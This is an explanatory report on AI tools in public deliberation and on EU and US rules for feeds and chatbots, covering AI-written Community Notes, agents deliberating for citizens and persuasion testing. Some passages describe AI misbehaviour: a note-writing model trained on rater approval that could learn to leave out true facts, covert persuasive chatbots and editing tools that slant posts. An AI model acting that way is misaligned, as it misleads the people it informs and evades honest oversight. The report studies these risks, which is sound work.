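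For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. This was probably mainly because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and later notes collect fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

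AI writing also creates a new feedback loop. SpaceXAI trains one of its note-writing models on what raters have found helpful, filters out drafts that are likely to fail, and deletes some notes after as few as three ratings. The ratings of the surviving notes can then inform later training. A model trained this way should get better at winning approval across the political divide. Notes with good sources and neutral wording usually win that approval, but training for it could also teach the model to leave out a true fact that one side dislikes.

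### Agents that stand in for citizens

Community Notes and the Habermas Machine still need people to write or vote. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that deliberate in a person's place. Each agent interviews a person about her views, then argues for those views in a discussion with other agents while a neutral agent drafts the policy.

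In the experiment, 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three procedures in random order and rated their satisfaction with each out of 10. Joining the discussion in person scored 7.6, sending an agent instead scored 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone scored 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person. That figure comes from one questionnaire. On the scores out of 10, agents closed only about half the gap.

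Everyone else in these discussions was an AI agent playing an invented person, so the experiment can't show how stand-ins compare with a meeting of real citizens. Anthis and colleagues asked participants which of the two they would prefer, and the answers were evenly split.

The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions in which simulated people gave their agents different instructions. Agents had more influence on the final budget when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also gained influence, while those running on Mistral Large lost it. Citizens who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, would therefore have more say than their neighbours. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but haven't tested this.

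### Minority views and biased mediators

Language models often under-represent minority opinions when they summarise, as Enríquez and colleagues warn. The Habermas Machine's simulated election doesn't solve this by itself, because every predicted ranking counts equally and three people in a group of five can outvote the other two.

The trials suggest that critiques help the minority. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. But these weights measure only how far a statement leans for or against a proposal. A statement could take a fair middle position on a parking charge and still leave out a disabled resident's reason for opposing it.

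Finding common ground is harder in larger groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, producing a statement of common ground at each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time. Participants could check the wording at every level. But if 100 residents share an unusual concern and sit one to a table, every table could leave it out. If they sat together, they would fill ten tables and the concern would reach the next level.

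The mediator can also be biased. AI models often shift the stance of messages they edit, and the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English. One remedy would be to let participants see and correct the predictions. In the online assembly, Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the group statements and the direction in which opinions moved. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the estimate pointed towards some influence and the sample was fairly small.

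### Agreement and good judgement

DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that people would endorse. It doesn't check facts, so five residents who all misunderstand the traffic figures could agree on a bad plan. Its creators reply that it should be one part of a longer process. Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, for example, hear from experts before they deliberate, a stage that the online assembly left out. The creators also argue that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. But they worry that with thousands of participants, the easiest statement to endorse would be a bland one, such as a wish for a pleasant town centre.

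AI agents may also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues had agents write open-ended policies for simulated people, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then had the agents divide a budget instead, because that forced trade-offs.

The 2022 version of Community Notes gave each note a provisional verdict, then excluded raters who had matched those verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar check on people who wrote notes, this removed about half the raters. The filter keeps out careless and malicious people, but it also removes people who are often right when most others are wrong. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes weighting raters by their consistency instead of their agreement with the majority.

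### Results that no institution must act on

The online assembly had no power over asylum policy, and participants in Anthis and colleagues' study divided an imaginary budget. Taiwan's government chose to use the Uber results but could have ignored them. People may compromise more readily when nothing depends on the outcome, so these trials can't show how the tools would perform when the losing side would have to accept a real decision, such as a new parking charge.

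Enríquez and colleagues would keep AI away from formal decisions and use it to help citizens inform themselves and hold leaders to account. This limits the damage a biased AI mediator could do, but it also leaves officials free to praise a consultation and ignore its findings.

Consultation can change policy when the institution in charge takes part. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the formula that allocates donated kidneys. The new formula won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. AI could speed up collecting and combining opinions, though probably not the bargaining between institutions.

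People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If the sceptics stay away, even a fair mediator will produce a statement that leaves out their views. The survey asked about AI in general and didn't let anyone try a tool, so experience might change some minds.

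Some critics object to removing the meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, but point out that it frees people from social pressure. They suggest that a human facilitator could use the software to draft statements, then edit them before sharing them with the group.

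## Policy options and how far the evidence supports them

Deliberation tools help only the citizens who use them, and most people will keep using commercial feeds and chatbots. Lawmakers can try to change those directly by limiting the data a feed learns from, what engineers train it to optimize, the features that keep people watching, the messages campaigns pay to spread, or what chatbots write. They can also leave the feedback loop alone and require companies to show outsiders how it works.

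The European Union has gone furthest with its Digital Services Act (DSA), which became law in 2022 and puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Part of the loop | Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records a feed learns from | A feed not based on profiling (DSA, Article 38) | Has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 |
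| What the ranking rewards | Duty to assess and reduce risks (DSA, Articles 34 and 35) | Has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 |
| What the ranking rewards for children | Limits on engagement signals (KIDS Act) | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Features that keep people watching | An off switch (Digital Fairness Act, Article 17) | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |
| Paid political messages | Labels and limits on targeting (political advertising regulation) | Has applied since October 2025 |
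| What AI systems write or select | Ban on harmful manipulation (AI Act, Article 5) | Has applied since February 2025 |
| What outsiders can check | Audits and researcher access (DSA, Articles 37 and 40) | Applies, with access to non-public data since October 2025 |

### Turning off personalisation

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling (predicting a person's interests or behaviour from data about them). Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings and, if users can choose between rankings, to make that choice easy to reach, as the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* describes. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that Article 38 also gives users the right to turn off personalised ads, because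 recommender systems select ads too.

If Ana chose this option, it would break the loop between her and the system, so pausing over a break-in video would no longer bring her more of them. But the law doesn't require a chronological feed, and TikTok's alternative shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. The loop that runs through the whole population would remain, because other people's engagement would still decide what she sees.

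Several platforms have resisted even this. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its duty to offer the option, among other things, and lost. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram back to the profiled feed after they had turned it off. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has filed a complaint that YouTube makes the option counter-intuitive and hard to reach. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), early audits found that platforms had implemented the user-choice rules only to a limited extent.

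The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has tried to close some of these gaps. Its guidelines (EDPB, 2025) say that platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards the profiled one, and stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiled one is on. Otherwise, a platform could keep recording Ana's pauses and use them as soon as she switched back.

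### What an opt-out leaves in place

Even a perfectly designed opt-out may have little effect on people who already use a ranked feed. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions, but switching it off had no detectable effect, partly because people kept following the accounts they had added while it was on. An opt-out also doesn't change what politicians and journalists write, since most of their readers still use the ranked feed.

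Letting users opt out of algorithmic ranking would stop it from adding new accounts to their feeds, and a user may want this for reasons unrelated to politics, such as privacy. But a legislator who wants to reverse a feed's past influence would need a further measure. A platform could show people who opt out a list of the accounts they first found through recommendations and ask which they want to keep. Nobody has tested whether this would change anyone's opinions. Some people would keep every account, and they might be right to, because a source can be useful even if an algorithm recommended it.

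Because of this asymmetry, the default feed for new users matters more than existing users' ability to opt out. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people join a platform and only 50 ever change the feed they start with. An opt-out rule would leave 950 of them with the ranked feed, while a law making the chronological feed the default would give 950 that feed instead, before any ranking has influenced whom they follow. This difference explains why companies fight harder over the default than over which feeds they must offer.

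Chronological defaults also have drawbacks. New users follow nobody, so their feeds would be almost empty. Chronological order favours whoever posts most often, and on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 it showed people more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. The evidence from X covers only one platform in one summer, and the opinion result is based on about 1,200 people. This evidence supports a trial with new accounts better than it supports a permanent rule for every platform.

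Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Those users may prefer the algorithm because it suits them or because they have grown used to it. Ashton and Franklin found the same problem with asking people to approve of their own changed preferences.

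### Letting users choose who ranks their feed

A more ambitious proposal, often called middleware, would separate ranking from the rest of the platform. X or Facebook would still store the posts, but users could choose a newspaper, a charity or a small company to rank them. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is among its best-known supporters. Bluesky already works this way. A 2025 Utah law, set to apply from July 2026, requires social media companies to let people take their data and connections to rival services, which would make outside rankings easier to build.

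If one company's formula ranks posts for most of a country, the company can change the slant of those feeds whenever it likes. Middleware would weaken that power by introducing competing formulas. This argument holds even if feeds don't have large effects on opinion.

The experiments so far assigned rankings at random, so they don't show which ones people would choose. A market in rankings could produce calm feeds for people who already want calm and partisan feeds for everyone else. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what each user said she wanted, the feeds were less angry but also contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Privacy is also difficult, because an outside company that ranks a user's feed has to see posts that her friends may have shared only with her.

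### Changing what a feed rewards

The DSA also lets regulators question the ranking itself. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create, including foreseeable negative effects on elections and civic discourse, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken both articles.

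The preliminary finding in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns mental health, not politics. According to the Commission, the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls this repetition the "rabbit hole effect", whereas the YouTube studies mostly used the term for a path towards extreme views.

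EU investigators analysed about 20,000 TikTok videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts, according to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026). They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that TikTok's software for varying the feed was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). It can still contest them, and could be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue if it loses.

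TikTok's risk report shows how a company can meet such a duty on paper. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium partly because it had removed videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software for varying the feed deals with videos that break no rules, so removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also reported how many people used its feed controls, but not what they achieved.

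It would be better to measure how often people still get long runs of similar videos. If this happens in 8% of sessions without the safeguard and 6% with it, the safeguard has prevented a quarter of the runs. TikTok may already have the data. Martin, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an internal review that mentioned a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive the company's changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

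The same articles cover elections, but the method would be hard to apply to them. Investigators could show that Ana received 200 legal videos about break-ins. To call that a harm to civic discourse, they would have to say how much a citizen ought to worry about crime, and voters disagree about that. Psychiatrists can testify about the effects of endless videos on eating disorders, but no profession has comparable authority over political priorities. The Commission's investigation of TikTok's role in Romania's election has a stronger basis where it concerns fake accounts and undeclared payments, because those are wrong whichever candidate they help.

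The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. Its proposed KIDS Act would go further and prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a feed that gave 99% of its weight to engagement and 1% to an occasional survey might comply without changing much.

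Experiments give only modest support for requiring platforms, for political reasons, to rank by a goal other than engagement. The five replacement rankings that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 points out of 40. That justifies longer and larger trials but is weak support for writing any one formula into law. *Agentic AI* notes that researchers still disagree about whether mixing other goals with engagement changes much across a whole platform. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" is also a warning, because the company presented it as good for users, but political parties then complained that it rewarded attacks. Penalising a recommender for shifting people's preferences has worked only on simulated users.

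Regulators could instead set a target and leave the ranking formula to the company, as they do with car emissions. For example, a rule could require that the ranking not raise the share of posts that users say they don't want to see. A platform could measure this by surveying a random sample of users each month. It would learn only what users chose to tell it about their politics, and the regulator wouldn't have to decide which posts are good.

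### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies this proposal and the KIDS Act as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal. If they adopt it, the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force (*The Digital Fairness Act*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

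The parts most relevant to feeds are:

- **Article 10** prohibits interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. An annex bans ten specific tricks, such as fake notifications, in all circumstances.
- **Article 17** covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch.

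The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act can apply to a free feed because it treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A design that manipulates a user into watching for another hour could therefore break the law even if she buys nothing. But the proposal protects her only as a consumer, so a feed that changed her vote without distorting any commercial decision would probably fall outside it.

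ITIF (2026), an American think tank, objects to the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and, it says, the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the targeted design features cause it. ITIF adds that a ban on encouraging "excessive" use could cover books and television. The first objection is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but a law can protect people's control over their time without diagnosing them with a disorder. Before the proposal appeared, Apple, Google and TikTok had argued that existing law already covered these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025).

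Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for EDRi, makes the opposite complaint in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, arguing that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She expects a repeat of Europe's cookie banners, where companies made refusal tiresome and people blamed the law.

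In the public consultation, 58% favoured turning these features off by default for everyone, and 78% favoured doing so for minors, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action*. The 58% figure is poor evidence of what Europeans in general want, because the more than 7,500 participants chose to take part and Domínguez de Olazábal describes the figure as a share of those who already supported EU action.

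The proposal would probably have small, indirect effects on democracy. Someone who turns off autoplay may watch fewer political videos, but the ranking still determines which ones. If the main worry is political, the best reason to support Article 17 is that it could reduce the reward for holding people's attention, which creates the incentive to change people through the feed.

### Manipulation and paid messages

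The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Article 5 prohibits an AI system only if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
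3. They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban probably wouldn't cover Ana's feed, because its engineers trained it to predict viewing and nobody set out to manipulate her. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues clearly meets the ban's first condition. But it moved opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that any particular person had decided differently, let alone suffered significant harm. The ban is therefore better suited to scams than to a slight slant in a product that millions use, although the slant could matter more to an election.

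Tsirtsis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI tools that edit or explain political posts. The AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence an election or how people vote, but a tool for polishing posts has no such purpose. The Act requires labels on AI-written text only when it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and not when a person reviews it and takes editorial responsibility. The high-risk rules also take effect later, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

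They doubt that the DSA would cover these tools either, because nobody has shown that slanted edits harm civic discourse. That may be too cautious, since Article 34 refers to "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, and to any relevant algorithmic system. A platform could therefore have to assess a tool like Grok's "Explain this post" button before anyone proves that it changed a vote. The Commission and the courts have yet to decide whether a small average slant counts as a "systemic risk".

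Since October 2025, a separate EU law has required political advertisements to carry a label naming who paid for them. Advertisers also need a person's explicit consent to use their data for targeting, and they may not profile people by sensitive traits such as religion or political opinion. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

The withdrawal of political ads may have made ranking more important. A party that can't buy reach on Facebook depends on the ranking system to spread its posts, and the Polish and Spanish parties described in Facebook's leaked documents thought that attacks were the way to get reach. No study has yet compared European parties' posts before and after the withdrawal, though the posts are public and the date is known.

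Rules on advertising also depend on someone declaring that a message is an advertisement. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) tested a similar rule, the DSA's ban on using profiling to target advertisements at minors. On TikTok, it found no sign of profiling in formal advertisements, but other commercial content, especially when undisclosed, clearly followed the young users' inferred interests. A campaign that secretly pays influencers, as some reportedly did in Romania, could avoid the rules on political advertising in the same way.

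### Testing chatbots before release

Some persuasion testing is already part of European policy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should evaluate. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

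Researchers know how to measure a chatbot's persuasiveness, but it is much harder to decide what score should count as a failure. Under a limit of 10 points on a 100-point scale, the AI in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues would fail because it moved people by about 13 points, while the champion debaters would pass. But a chatbot that talks someone out of a false belief about vaccines could also fail. A persuasion score also doesn't measure how many people will have such a conversation.

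Regulators would do better to test how a model persuades. Costello and colleagues found that telling a chatbot to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Regulators could therefore instruct a model to argue for a position and count its false factual claims, or check whether it agrees to argue covertly. A model that did well could still mislead by omission.

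A neutrality test would look for slant that nobody requested. The results from Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest testing the product people use, because the opinions a model states when asked only moderately predict how it edits other people's posts. They also suggest measuring more than the average shift, and the invented example below shows why. It uses three editing tools and two posts about the parking charge, scored from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

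| | Supporter's post | Opponent's post | Average shift | Distance between the posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.70 | 0.30 | | 0.40 |
| Tool A | 0.75 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| Tool B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Tool C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |

A test of the average would detect only Tool A. It would miss Tool B, which makes both residents sound more extreme than they are, and Tool C, which makes them sound as if they hardly disagree.

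For a tool that rewrites posts, neutrality fairly clearly means preserving the writer's position. Neutrality is harder to judge in a chatbot that answers questions, because the facts don't always favour both sides equally. If Grok supports one side's posts more often, that could be bias or accuracy, and a rule requiring equal support would penalise it even if its answers were accurate.

Requiring companies to publish the instructions they give chatbots would help outsiders trace a chatbot's slant to its source. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace most of Grok's slant on abortion to a single guideline because X had made its instructions public. With the instructions, outsiders can run the same test with and without each line and argue openly about whether the line belongs there. But a company can also build a slant into the model's training, and published instructions would not reveal it.

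### What outsiders can check

Nearly all of these rules depend on someone being able to see what a platform does. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the resulting reports and found that auditors used different methods. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing a setting. Meta's auditors confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach. Their reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. Neither method shows whether users understand the choice or notice any difference.

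Another limit of the transparency rules is that platforms have to name the main factors in a ranking but don't have to disclose how they weight each one, according to Freshfields, a law firm. In the parking example, changing the weight of a reply from 1 to 10 moved the accusation above the explanation. A platform could make that change without revising its public description.

Article 40 is more promising. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. They could request, for example, data on which accounts people first followed through a recommendation, or the results of experiments the company has already run. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Voluntary cooperation has weakened. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every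 platform has withdrawn from a commitment to fund an independent body for sharing data with researchers.

Giving researchers access to data doesn't by itself change a feed, and it creates privacy risks when the data concern individuals' politics. It also doesn't let researchers make a platform test different rankings on whole towns. A law could require the largest platforms to run a few such trials, with outside academics in charge of the design, as in the Facebook studies of 2020. The platforms would object to the cost, and some users would object to being part of an experiment, though companies already experiment on them constantly without publishing the results.

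### Free speech in the United States

American lawmakers have less room to act because the First Amendment protects editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a Texas law that stopped large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and a Florida law that limited how they moderated political candidates and news organisations. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, which hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, and that a state may not interfere to "advance its own vision of ideological balance".

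A law that required Facebook to promote bridging posts, or to show equal numbers of posts from left and right, would therefore probably fail in court. The Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves the decisions to an AI. Much of an engagement-ranked feed might respond only to behaviour, but every major platform also applies content standards, and the two are hard to separate.

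The protection may make platforms easier to sue. Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. About eight weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court held that the law didn't block a lawsuit against TikTok over a child's death, because TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech.

States have focused on children. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that require platforms to get a parent's consent before giving a minor an "addictive feed", roughly one based on the user's own data. New York's law takes effect only 180 days after its attorney general issues final rules. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes on posts. TikTok has settled a case with Alabama, but Martin reports that EU officials told journalists the settlement deals less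 deeply with the recommender system than their own case does.

Several bills would apply to adults, but Congress has passed none of them. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, first introduced in the Senate in 2019, would require large platforms to offer a feed that uses no personal data except what people have deliberately provided. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would give researchers access to platform data. The Algorithm Accountability Act of 2025 would let people sue when a recommendation algorithm contributes to physical injury or death.

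In American courts, a government that restricts speech usually has to prove that it is addressing a real harm. That would be difficult for political effects on adults, because changing a feed has small effects on average, and several large experiments found none. Rules that give users a choice or give researchers data restrict platforms less and so need less proof, though companies have also challenged disclosure laws.

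### Who would control the ranking

A serious objection to several of these policies is that every government that regulates political feeds, including a democratic one, has an interest in what they show. The Commission both enforces the DSA and takes sides in political disputes, and it keeps its methods for testing TikTok secret so that platforms can't game the tests. In an emergency that threatens public security or health, Article 36 of the DSA lets the Commission require platforms to take extra measures, which can include changing their recommender systems. The DSA limits this power by letting the company choose the measures and by setting a time limit.

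American officials have called the DSA censorship, and in December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create it, from entering the country. But the US government has also intervened. A 2024 law forced TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of TikTok's American business, which passed in January 2026 to a joint venture that planned to retrain the recommender on American data. One of the venture's main investors is Oracle, whose co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump. The transfer shows that a government can influence who controls a feed without passing a law about speech, but none of this proves that anyone changed how TikTok ranks political videos.

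Chatbots are open to similar pressure. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order covers only government purchases, but few developers want to maintain two versions of a model, so it may also affect what they sell to the public. Officials decide what counts as neutral, and a European neutrality test would raise the same problem.

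Some of these policies would be much easier for a government to abuse than others. An official who wanted to protect the ruling party could do little with a rule that platforms must keep a user's choice of feed, or that approved researchers can see the results of past experiments. But she could suppress coverage of a strike if she had the power to order platforms to show less "divisive" content. The more a rule depends on judging political content, the stronger the evidence of harm should be before a legislature adopts it, but the evidence is weakest for the rules that require the most judgement.

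Publishing governments' requests to platforms would be an inexpensive safeguard. The DSA already requires platforms to report how many orders they receive from national authorities, such as orders to remove illegal posts. But that requirement doesn't cover informal requests, such as when a minister's office calls to ask that a legal post appear lower in people's feeds.
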